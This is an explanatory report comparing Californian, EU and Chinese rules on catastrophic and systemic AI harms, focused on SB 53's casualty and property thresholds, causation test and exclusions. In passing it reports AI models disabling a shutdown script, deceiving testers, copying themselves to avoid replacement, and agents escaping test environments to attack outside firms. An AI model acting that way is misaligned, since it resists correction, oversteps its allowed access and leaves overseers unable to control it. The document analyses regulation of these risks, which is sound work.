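# Which harms count as catastrophic or systemic under Chinese, EU and Californian frontier AI rules

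## The three sets of rules and what depends on their definitions of harm

California, the European Union and China have each written rules or official guidance on the severe harms that the most capable AI models could cause. These general-purpose models learn from very large amounts of data and can write, program, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments fear that such a model could help someone build a weapon or attack computer networks, or that people could lose the ability to direct it and shut it down.

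The Californian, EU and Chinese rules differ in how they define the harms they cover. Legislators in California and the EU did not intend to cover most everyday failures of AI, such as a chatbot's bad tax advice. California sets a threshold number of casualties or amount of property damage. The EU uses a legal test with no numerical threshold and lists four risks that always count. China sorts risks by where they arise, and its list is by far the longest. The same harm can be covered by one set of rules but not another. For example, AI-driven manipulation of a whole population is on the EU and Chinese lists but is not among the kinds of incident in California's definition.

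### The three instruments

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a binding statute. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The statute defines this as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A foundation model is, roughly, one with broad training data and general output that people can adapt to many tasks. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar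 year, including affiliates' revenue.

The EU's rules come in two layers. The AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, is binding law, and part of it covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The duties on these providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in July 2025 that the Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" without specifying what that means in practice.

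The second layer, the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but providers have an incentive to sign because, as CSET explained, regulators will treat adherence as evidence of compliance with the Act, while a provider that does not sign has to prove compliance some other way. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters wrote that they had assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the 10^25 figure could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

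China's text, by contrast, is non-binding guidance. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The committee released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), and version 2.0 a year later. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) on 新华网, the state news agency's site. The framework addresses developers, service providers and users of AI in general, so it covers a hospital that runs a surgical robot as well as a laboratory that trains a frontier model.

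Computing thresholds determine which models and companies the Californian and European rules cover. The thresholds do not measure harm, so a model far above both may pose no catastrophic or systemic risk, and a dangerous model below them may not be subject to the duties.

### Harm, risk and capability

Harms, risks and capabilities need to be distinguished because different rules address different ones. A harm is damage that has already happened, such as deaths or a hospital network outage. A risk is the prospect of harm, which depends on how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. A capability is something a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it to hurt somebody.

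Weapons show the difference between capability, risk and harm most clearly. All three sets of rules are concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or materials. Suppose a developer gives laboratory planning problems to two groups of people without specialist training, one with access to the model and the other with only a search engine. If the first group does much better, the model has provided uplift, which is the ability a person gains from using it. That result would establish a capability, but no harm occurs until somebody acts, and the risk also depends on who can get access to the model, whether its safeguards hold, how many people would want to misuse it, and whether they could obtain materials and do the practical work.

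A model's risk depends on where it is deployed as well as on how capable it is. A mediocre model in charge of a chemical plant's valves may pose far more risk than a very capable one on a sealed server.

SB 53 is based on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activities will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. Large developers must set capability thresholds for identifying models that could pose such a risk. Actual harm matters mainly for incident reports, where much less harm can be enough. For example, loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident if it injures one person.

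Under the EU's definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The Code's drafters describe this link to the most advanced models as the core of the definition. A grave harm that any older model could equally cause is therefore hard to classify as systemic, however many victims it has. Where the Code's appendix on identifying risks is unclear, signatories are to interpret it in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's own definition of systemic risk. The levels they use to decide whether a risk is acceptable are also mainly levels of capability.

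The Governance Framework first classifies risks by their source: inherent risks in the technology, application risks from its use, and derivative risks to society at large. Some inherent risks are technical defects. The first listed is "hallucination", a model's tendency to produce false statements. The class also includes models that refuse a user's instructions or deceive the people who test them, and a box in the text describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. The framework lists these risks without requiring an identifiable victim. It then grades severity, considering the setting in which people use the system, how advanced it is, and how widely it is used.

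The three sets of rules differ in how they treat a laboratory result that reveals a dangerous ability before anyone has been harmed. In China, the result can match an entry in the classification straight away. Under the EU's Code, it can move a model into a higher tier. In California, it matters only if it makes an incident of the required size and kind foreseeable, and the developer must be able to explain how that incident would come about.

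### What the definitions decide

Nearly every duty in SB 53 refers back to catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a developer safety framework, which the statute defines as the company's protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the thresholds just mentioned, the mitigations that apply when a model reaches them, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), and risks from models the company uses only internally. It doesn't have to cover political persuasion, though a company may choose to include it.

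California's definition of catastrophic risk also determines which risk assessments developers must disclose. Any frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with a new model, giving basic facts such as its release date and intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, by default every three months. These provisions don't require it to publish findings about other dangers, such as a model's effect on users' mental health.

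The definition also limits which statements SB 53 prohibits. The law bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that expects its model to help with an attack that would kill forty people and do little damage to property could say that the model poses no catastrophic risk, and the statement would be accurate under the statutory definition. It is less clear whether it would mislead a reader who takes the words in their ordinary sense. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so the company might still be liable under them.

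SB 53 does not ban developers from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. It requires them to assess and disclose such risks and to follow their own frameworks. If a developer's framework commits it to withholding such a model, releasing the model is a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million that only the Attorney General can seek. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, though smaller ones also have duties under the statute.

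SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that deal specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term helps determine what local governments may still regulate. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so the figures of 50 people and $1 billion will stay the same unless the legislature changes them.

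In the EU, the classification matters more because it can delay a product. Under the Code, a signatory must identify the systemic risks from its model, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat these steps. It must complete this process at least once before placing the model on the EU market. The signatory must always consider four specified systemic risks (CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation) and look for others, including risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. If a harm fails the legal test, the Code doesn't require the signatory to evaluate it or add safeguards against it, though other EU law may.

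Signatories set the acceptable level of risk themselves. CSET regarded this as tolerable because signatories must define their systemic risk tiers beforehand, which stops them from adjusting the standard when a launch is near. This protection is partial because the Code also allows a signatory to update its framework if it records how and why. Most of the resulting documents go to the Commission's AI Office, and signatories publish summaries only under limited conditions. The European definition therefore mostly determines what a regulator sees, unlike California's, which determines what the public can read.

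A company subject to both SB 53 and the Code can try to satisfy them with one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit both (OpenAI, 2026). Its contents page lists risk tiers for the Code's four specified risks and a section on "critical safety incidents", which is California's term.

The Chinese classification works less directly. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the Governance Framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). This is an academic's reading, not an enforcement policy, but it fits the document's origin in a standards committee. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treated version 2.0 as a roadmap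 for standards. Under version 3.0, according to a Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, the Governance Framework informs national standards, those inform rules for particular industries, and companies then grade their own systems on a five-level scale.

China's binding obligations come from rules outside the Governance Framework. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that three Chinese government bodies issued a policy in May 2026 that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence). The policy requires developers to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour. Work has also begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If the Governance Framework lists a harm, a company in China therefore has reason to expect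 official attention to it, and perhaps a future standard, but the company's current legal duties depend on the binding rules.

The table sets the three side by side. Its third column concerns the measure of harm and leaves out the computing thresholds.

| Instrument | Unit of judgement | Number? | Listed harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A foreseeable and material risk of one incident of a set size | Yes: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks or certain serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model's evasion of control |
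| AI Act and the Code | A large-scale risk specific to high-impact capabilities | No | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation; signatories must identify others |
| Governance Framework 3.0 | The source of a risk, then its grade | No single cut-off; five grades | Technical defects, weapons misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control, cognitive warfare, ideological and social harms, among others |

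## California: counting deaths, injuries and property damage

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in section 22757.11(c)(1) of California's Business and Professions Code. To meet the definition, a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight.

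Under the statute, a model poses a catastrophic risk only if it could cause large enough harm through one of the listed routes. The definition is narrowed further by a test of how much the model contributed to the harm and by several exclusions.

### What the numbers count

In AGORA's text of the act, the casualty threshold is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The most natural reading counts the dead and the seriously injured together, because the phrase gives only one number of people. The act's call for liberal construction in line with its purposes also favours the combined total. A stricter reading would require at least 51 deaths or at least 51 serious injuries.

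The table applies the figures to single incidents, assuming each time that the model took a listed route.

| Harm in one incident | Large enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dead, 25 seriously injured | Yes | 55 people in total |
| Exactly 50 dead, nobody injured | No | The total must exceed 50 |
| Nobody dead, 51 seriously injured | Yes | Serious injuries count without any deaths |
| 45 dead, 200 with minor injuries | No | Minor injuries do not count |
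| 40 dead, $900 million in damage | No | Each measure falls short, and the two do not combine |
| No casualties, $1.2 billion stolen | Yes | Property loss is enough without casualties |

Real cases will be less clear, partly because SB 53 does not define "serious injury". California's criminal law and its workplace safety law each define a similar term, but SB 53 refers to neither definition. A severed spine obviously counts, but a night in hospital after breathing smoke and lasting psychological harm are both arguable.

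The statute covers tangible and intangible property, so stolen bank balances and wiped databases can count as well as burnt buildings, but a fall in a company's share price cannot. It is less clear whether sales lost during a week-long outage count, because the business has lost income it expected rather than something it owned.

The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no percentage for this, so each developer has to decide how likely an incident of this size must be before it counts.

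SB 53 repeats the same figures in the Labor Code provisions that protect whistleblowers, but the definition there refers to any foundation model, not only a frontier model. An employee responsible for assessing these risks at a frontier developer could therefore be protected for reporting a danger from one of the company's smaller models.

### Two common misreadings

Many summaries give the casualty threshold as fifty deaths and omit serious injuries. The synopsis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill for Assembly members, refers to "more than 50 deaths", although the full wording, including serious injuries, appears a page later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, also mentions only deaths. The omission matters because the seriously injured can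 far outnumber the dead. A chemical release that killed eight people and left sixty with permanent lung damage would meet the statute's casualty threshold, but a reader who had learned the rule as "fifty deaths" would think it fell short.

The other misreading treats the two parts of the test as alternatives. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described catastrophic risk as any one of at least 50 deaths, the involvement of a chemical or biological weapon, or theft or damage above $1 billion. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes serious injuries but also lists the casualty figure and expert help with weapons as separate items. Its thresholds of "50 or more" people and "at least" $1 billion would also include cases exactly at the thresholds, which the statute excludes. In the statute, the words "arising from a single incident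 involving a frontier model" connect the amount of harm to the list of routes, so both parts of the test must be met.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both harm on a set scale and a listed type of model conduct. If either were enough, the definition would be far too wide. It would cover any expert-level help with a chemical weapon, even if the weapon could kill only one person. It would also cover any billion-dollar loss, including one from a bank's AI model making lawful but disastrous trades under its staff's supervision.

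### The three routes

After vetoing an earlier bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a working group on frontier models. The group recommended that lawmakers concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people already face from older technologies such as search engines. The committee traced the routes to this recommendation, arguing that each describes something that used to require an expert.

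California's weapons route covers cases where a human does the harm and a model assists. A search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can also combine that information and guide the person through making one. Help with either creating or releasing a weapon is enough, so the route would cover a model that taught an attacker how to disperse a stolen nerve agent. It does not cover conventional explosives. If a model helped someone plan a truck bombing that killed 200 people, the weapons route would not apply, and neither would the route for unsupervised crimes, because a person directed the attack.

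Cyberattacks and the listed crimes count only if the model itself acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The committee reasoned that models can operate with little or no human prompting and so might commit crimes in a way that earlier software could not. The requirement excludes cyberattacks that a person directs. "Meaningful" is undefined, although glancing at a log once a day presumably would not count as meaningful supervision. The list of crimes is short and omits arson and vandalism, so an unsupervised model that burned down $2 billion of empty warehouses would not obviously qualify unless it did so by hacking or had also evaded its developer's or user's control.

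If a model evades the control of its developer or user and the resulting incident is large enough, the definition can cover it even without a crime or a particular kind of damage. The evidence in the committee's September 2025 analysis came mostly from experiments, such as one in which a model due for replacement copied its code onto the computer meant for its successor. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed considerably about the extent of the danger. A year later, CalMatters reported real cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of testing environments and attacked outside companies. Those events look like evasion of control, and probably like unsupervised cyberattacks too, but nothing in CalMatters' account suggests more than 50 casualties or a loss near $1 billion.

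### Crimes that require intent

The list of crimes covers a model's behaviour only if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Those crimes depend on a state of mind, but the statute does not specify what state of mind to assume for the hypothetical human. For example, a driver who kills a pedestrian through a moment's inattention has not committed murder.

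Courts generally try to avoid readings that leave part of a clause with almost no effect. That weighs against the argument that a model has no intentions, so its conduct can never match a crime that requires them. Another reading looks only at the outward act and assumes that the human had whatever intent the crime requires. The reference to "the conduct" gives this reading some support, but it is too broad, because almost any fatal accident becomes murder if the reader can assume malice.

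It seems more workable to infer purpose from behaviour, as juries do with people. If an agent steals a company's files, threatens to publish them unless it is paid, and hides the messages from its operator, it has done what would be extortion in a human. An agent that misreads an invoice and pays the wrong supplier has done what we would call a mistake if a person did it. This approach doesn't require deciding whether the model really has intentions, but it makes the records of what the model did and wrote along the way important evidence.

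The puzzle matters most for accidents. It doesn't affect cyberattacks, where the comparison with a human doesn't apply, or cases where a model has evaded control, where its purpose is irrelevant. But suppose a model running a city's water treatment plant without supervision gets the chlorine dose wrong and seriously injures 60 people. It hasn't attacked a computer or evaded anyone's control, and a human who made the same careless mistake would not be a murderer. The harm is large enough, but it probably falls outside all three routes.

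### Why separate events may never add up

The deaths, injuries or losses must come from a single incident, a term the law also leaves undefined. One release of nerve agent in a railway station is a single incident however many people it injures, and the same is probably true of one piece of malware that spreads to hospitals in twenty cities. But if a model gave ten unconnected people expert-level help with chemical weapons and each of them killed ten people, a hundred people would die without any one incident killing more than ten.

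It is harder to decide whether fraud counts as a single incident. A model that takes $2,000 from each of 600,000 people has taken $1.2 billion. If one agent ran the whole scheme over a weekend, there is a good case for calling it a single incident. That would be difficult to defend if thousands of copies of the model each devised their own frauds over a year. A common cause, a shared plan and closeness in time all seem relevant, though none of them appears in the statute.

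The intrusions Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 raise the same problem on a small scale. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, Anthropic's Claude models left their testing environments and got into three outside organisations. If each had lost $400 million, whether the definition applied would depend on whether the intrusions counted as one incident or three.

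Harm from separate incidents can therefore accumulate indefinitely without meeting the threshold. A model that contributed to one death a week would have contributed to more than a hundred after two years without getting any closer to it. The legislature probably intended this, since its findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, all of which could do their damage in one event. SB 53's definition is still a poor guide to the total harm a model causes.

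### How the figure came to be 50

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wrote SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable such harm, and would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Its definition of harm could therefore have kept a product off the market, which SB 53's cannot do directly. Commentators usually put SB 1047's damage threshold at $500 million, half of SB 53's.

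In the passages of his veto message that the committee quotes, the governor objects that the bill selected models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that it lacked an empirical basis. His objection doesn't seem to have been about the size of the harm.

An earlier 2025 draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By the version of 5 September 2025, the casualty figure had fallen to 50 and the property wording had changed to damage or loss.

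Lowering the casualty threshold broadened the definition, although most of the other late changes weakened the bill. To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The committee's list of these changes does not include the lower casualty threshold. In its discussion of scope, the committee gives reasons for the routes but none for choosing 50 people or $1 billion, so these figures are best treated as a political judgement about how much harm counts as catastrophic.

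*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, reports that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Other states have not necessarily copied California's numbers, and a CSIS comparison of the American bills found casualty figures ranging from 50 to 100. New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature first passed it in 2025, used 100 deaths or serious injuries, as did California's earlier draft. New York has since amended the act, so a developer working out its duties there should check the definition in the final text rather than assume either number applies.

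### Whether the bar is too high

Critics of the threshold gained a strong example in the summer of 2026. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 had not covered the attack by OpenAI's agents, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. CalMatters found that supporters of tighter regulation wanted a lower threshold to cover more such events. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, blamed lobbying by the technology industry for weakening the law.

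Defenders reply that the law was meant only for the worst cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described many of its provisions as focused on the most serious potential risks from AI. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* treats the limited scope as the law's strength. It suggests that SB 53, despite its flaws, could be a model for other states, so that developers don't face different definitions in each one. The legislature's findings also show that it intended to alert the public to serious risks without burdening smaller companies.

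The two sides are partly discussing different provisions. The complaint about the hacks is mainly about which incidents companies must report. SB 53 defines those separately, as "critical safety incidents". Lawmakers could require companies to report every serious intrusion without changing the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds. OpenAI has asked for something similar. Engadget reported that the company wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose confidential information.

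The definition of catastrophic risk also covers foreseeable future harm, so an intrusion that hurt nobody can still be relevant. If the intrusion shows that a model can escape and break into well-defended networks, an incident costing more than $1 billion may have become foreseeable, and a large developer would have to account for that in its assessments. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the developer itself makes that inference, using capability thresholds it also sets.

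### The proposals of November 2026 and the yearly review

On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws, including wider reporting of loss-of-control incidents. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*), and Newsom presented it on 18 November. It proposes state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, emergency shutdown powers, and a power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15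 days.

None of the recommendations in these accounts would change the casualty figure, the property figure or the routes. They would attach stronger duties to the existing idea of catastrophic risk, and they have no legal force until the legislature acts. However, the shutdown power might add a second test. UA.News reported that officials could halt a model if there were compelling evidence of either an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of loss of human control. The second ground, as described, has no minimum number of casualties. Whether "catastrophic" in the first ground would have the same meaning as in SB 53 depends on how lawmakers draft the bill.

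Two bills that Newsom had already signed that September also don't change how much harm counts as catastrophic, judging by the description in Random Lengths News. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

The Department of Technology's yearly review, under section 22757.14, likewise concerns only who the law covers. The department could suggest replacing the computing threshold with a measure of capability, which might bring in models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Carnegie Endowment said in 2025 that these models fell below the threshold, even though US government testing had found them unusually easy to hijack. With that change, more developers would have to apply the same 50-person test. The $1 billion property threshold is not adjusted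 for inflation, so it will slowly fall in real terms.

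## California: causation and the harms left out

An incident can meet SB 53's size threshold and follow one of its listed routes but still fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. In AGORA's copy of the act, the definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm. The act defines "deploy" but not "foreseeable", "material" or "materially contribute". Its four exclusions cover publicly accessible information, lawful activity of the federal government, some harms involving other software, and falls in the value of equity.

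### A foreseeable and material risk

"Foreseeable" most naturally refers to what a reasonable developer would anticipate, so a company could not escape the definition by declining to test its model. Californian negligence law uses the word in roughly this way, and generally requires people to anticipate the kind of harm that might follow, but not the exact sequence of events. On that approach, misuse would be foreseeable if a developer could predict that somebody would probably get past its safeguards, even if it could not predict who or how. What counts as foreseeable also changes with the evidence. Before July 2026, a company might have argued that the idea of its agents breaking into an outside business during a test was far-fetched, but that would be hard to maintain now.

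"Material" is harder to interpret. In American securities law, whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its size, so a small chance of an enormous loss can be material. A court could read SB 53 the same way. But a developer might argue that the casualty and property figures already cover size, so "material" refers only to probability.

The act sets no minimum probability and no period over which to measure it. Suppose two developers each estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance that, in the year after release, someone will use their model to make a chemical weapon and seriously injure 2,000 people. One calls the risk immaterial because there is a 99.9% chance that nothing will happen. The other multiplies the chance by the number of victims, gets an expected two serious injuries a year, and calls the risk material. The second developer might add that ten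 such models on the market would together carry a risk of about 1% a year, if the risks were independent.

Neither developer has obviously misread the statute. If they are large developers, both must summarise their assessments, but they need not include the probability. One company could therefore report "no catastrophic risk" and the other issue a warning, without readers learning that their estimates were identical. The estimates would also be very uncertain, because nobody has a record of past attacks to calculate them from.

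The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that the definition lacked objective thresholds and left room for subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators, as quoted in an Assembly floor analysis of the bill as it stood on 2 September 2025 (*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025)). The group said the definition used the phrase "materially likely", but the enacted text does not contain it. The complaint about thresholds is only half right, because the definition sets a precise threshold for the size of the harm but none for its likelihood.

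### The developer's activities

The causal test starts with something the developer does. Each of the four activities covers a different way for harm to begin:

- Development includes training, so a model that attacks an outside network during a training run could qualify before anyone has released it.
- Storage covers a company that keeps a dangerous model on a badly protected server, from which thieves copy the weights.
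- Use covers a company's internal work with its own model.
- Deployment means making the model available to third parties, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

The exception for evaluation probably makes little difference here. If a model escapes from outside testers, the developer that lent it to them has not "deployed" it, but lending it would probably count as part of developing it.

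Models that other people modify are a harder case. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked lawmakers to exclude models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified from a developer's obligations, according to the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted text has no such exclusion. If a company publishes a model's weights and someone else removes the safeguards, the developer has to consider whether it could foresee this and whether publishing the weights would materially contribute to the resulting harm. People remove safeguards from published models often enough that a developer can usually foresee it.

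### What counts as a material contribution

A contribution does not have to be the only cause of a harm, or even the main one. An attacker may rely on a model, a stolen chemical and an accomplice with laboratory experience, and all three can contribute to the harm. But the word "materially" must exclude trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in the attacker's notes.

When a harm has several causes, California's civil courts already ask whether someone's conduct was a "substantial factor" in it, which the state's standard jury instructions explain as more than a remote or trivial factor. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, the state supreme court called this a fairly broad standard, requiring only that a contribution be more than negligible or theoretical. It was enough for a worker with cancer to prove that exposure to the defendant's product had been a substantial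 factor in adding to the risk, without proving which company's fibres had started the disease.

That approach would suit SB 53 fairly well, because it would often be impossible to prove which piece of advice made an attack succeed. But conduct is normally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, unless two independent causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. If a team of experienced chemists would have carried out the same attack on the same day without the model, then a model that saved them an afternoon's reading probably did not contribute materially.

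SB 53 does not state a counterfactual test. An early text of its predecessor, SB 1047, included one, covering only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The absence of that wording from SB 53 gives some support to a looser reading, in which a model can contribute materially to an attack that would have been possible anyway.

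The choice between these readings can decide whether an incident is large enough to count as catastrophic. Suppose a group could already have seriously injured 40 people with a chemical weapon, and a model's advice on dispersal raises the number to 80. If only the additional victims count, the model has contributed to 40 serious injuries, which is too few. If its advice shaped the whole attack, it has contributed to all 80, which is enough.

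Counting all 80 people seems the better reading, because nobody could identify the 40 who would have escaped injury without the model, and the act is to be construed liberally.

A summary by the law firm Goodwin (2025) keeps the words "foreseeable and material risk" but describes a risk that the developer's use of a frontier model "could cause" the harm. That wording suggests too narrow a causal test, since a model can materially contribute to a harm caused mainly by other things.

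Courts may rarely have to decide what "materially contribute" means. SB 53 does not make developers pay victims, and only the Attorney General can seek its penalties, so the question would mostly come up in a dispute about whether a company had misdescribed a risk or failed to report an incident.

### Publicly accessible information

The first exclusion covers risks from information that a model gives its users, if the public can already get that information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. For example, a model might repeat the toxicity figures in a public-health handbook. Someone might use those figures to choose a poison, but the risk would not count because the figures were already available in the handbook.

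The exclusion applies only to information. If an unsupervised agent breaks into a bank using a method from a public security bulletin, the exclusion does not apply, because the danger comes from the break-in. The exclusion therefore matters most for the weapons route, where a person acts on the model's advice.

The public source also cannot be another foundation model. A developer cannot excuse its model's weapons advice by showing that a competitor's chatbot, or a small, freely available model, gives the same advice. The rule is less clear if someone posts the chatbot's answer on a website. The website is not a foundation model, but if it counted as an independent source, one posted answer would exempt every later model.

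This table applies the exclusion to some typical outputs.

| Model's output | Closest public source | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity figures | A handbook with the same figures | Yes |
| An English translation of a method | A German patent describing it | Probably |
| A recipe | Another company's chatbot | No |
| A complete plan drawn from 20 papers | The papers, none of which contains the plan | Probably not |
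| Advice on why a user's last attempt failed | A general textbook | Probably not |

### When a model assembles public facts

The fourth row matters most in practice. Frontier models learn largely from public text, so a developer could argue that almost any dangerous answer consists of public facts. One paper describes a reaction, a patent describes the equipment, and a government report explains why an earlier attack failed. Anyone who knows where to look can find each of these, but no single source gives a beginner all the steps.

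For a beginner, most of the uplift may come from having the information assembled. Someone without training does not know which papers matter, which of two conflicting methods works, or what a paper omits because specialists already know it. The committee's contrast between search engines and frontier models rests on the same reasoning. The committee also cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to explore whether people without specialist training could get help creating a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had identified four potential pandemic pathogens and obtained protocols and the names of DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders.

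The exercise illustrates the worry, but it cannot show how much the chatbots added. As the committee describes it, no comparison group used only a search engine, and nobody tried to make anything in a laboratory.

A defender of the exclusion can reply that the words "substantially similar form" already account for how information is put together. Twenty scattered papers are not substantially similar to one ordered set of instructions, so the exclusion does not apply to the instructions. This reply fits the text. Applying the exclusion to each fact separately would remove most of the weapons route, and courts would be reluctant to conclude that lawmakers listed expert-level help with weapons and then excluded nearly all of it a few lines later.

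But the reply does not say how much assembly makes a model's output different enough from the public version. For example, a model might combine two chapters of the same textbook, or put a published protocol into plainer language and list the materials to buy. Developers will have to judge such cases themselves, and they have an interest in finding the public version similar.

Obscure documents are also a problem. Suppose a complete and dangerous protocol sits in the appendix of a forgotten thesis on a university website. A user would probably never have found it, but a model that reproduces it provides it in the same form, so the exclusion seems to apply. SB 1047 handled this case better. Its exclusion, as quoted in the online commentary *Guide to SB 1047*, required the information to be "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". SB 53 does not mention an ordinary person. But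 the wording quoted from SB 1047 did not mention the form of the information, so it was less helpful when a model assembles information.

Uplift experiments would help developers with both problems. But they measure what people can do, and the exclusion depends on what information is available and in what form.

### Federal activity, other software and equity

The exclusion for "lawful activity of the federal government" would cover an authorised American military operation in which a frontier model disabled a foreign power grid and caused $2 billion in damage. It would not cover the same operation by a foreign government, or any activity by California's agencies. Because it covers only the federal activity itself, the developer would still have to consider what might happen if thieves stole the model from a federal computer. Under a separate clause, the act does not apply where it strictly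 conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer.

The software exclusion excludes harm caused by a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. Suppose criminals use an unsupervised automated system to attack banks. Conventional malware finds the weaknesses and moves the money, and a frontier model only translates the ransom notes. The translation is probably not a material contribution, even if the banks lose more than $1 billion. If the model chose the targets and wrote the commands, it would have contributed materially, even though other programs carried them out.

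This exclusion differs only slightly from the main definition, which already requires a material contribution, but from the developer's activities rather than from the model. The exclusion covers harm "caused by" a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. So a model can apparently be one of the causes of a harm without materially contributing to it, which suggests that a "material" contribution must be of some importance.

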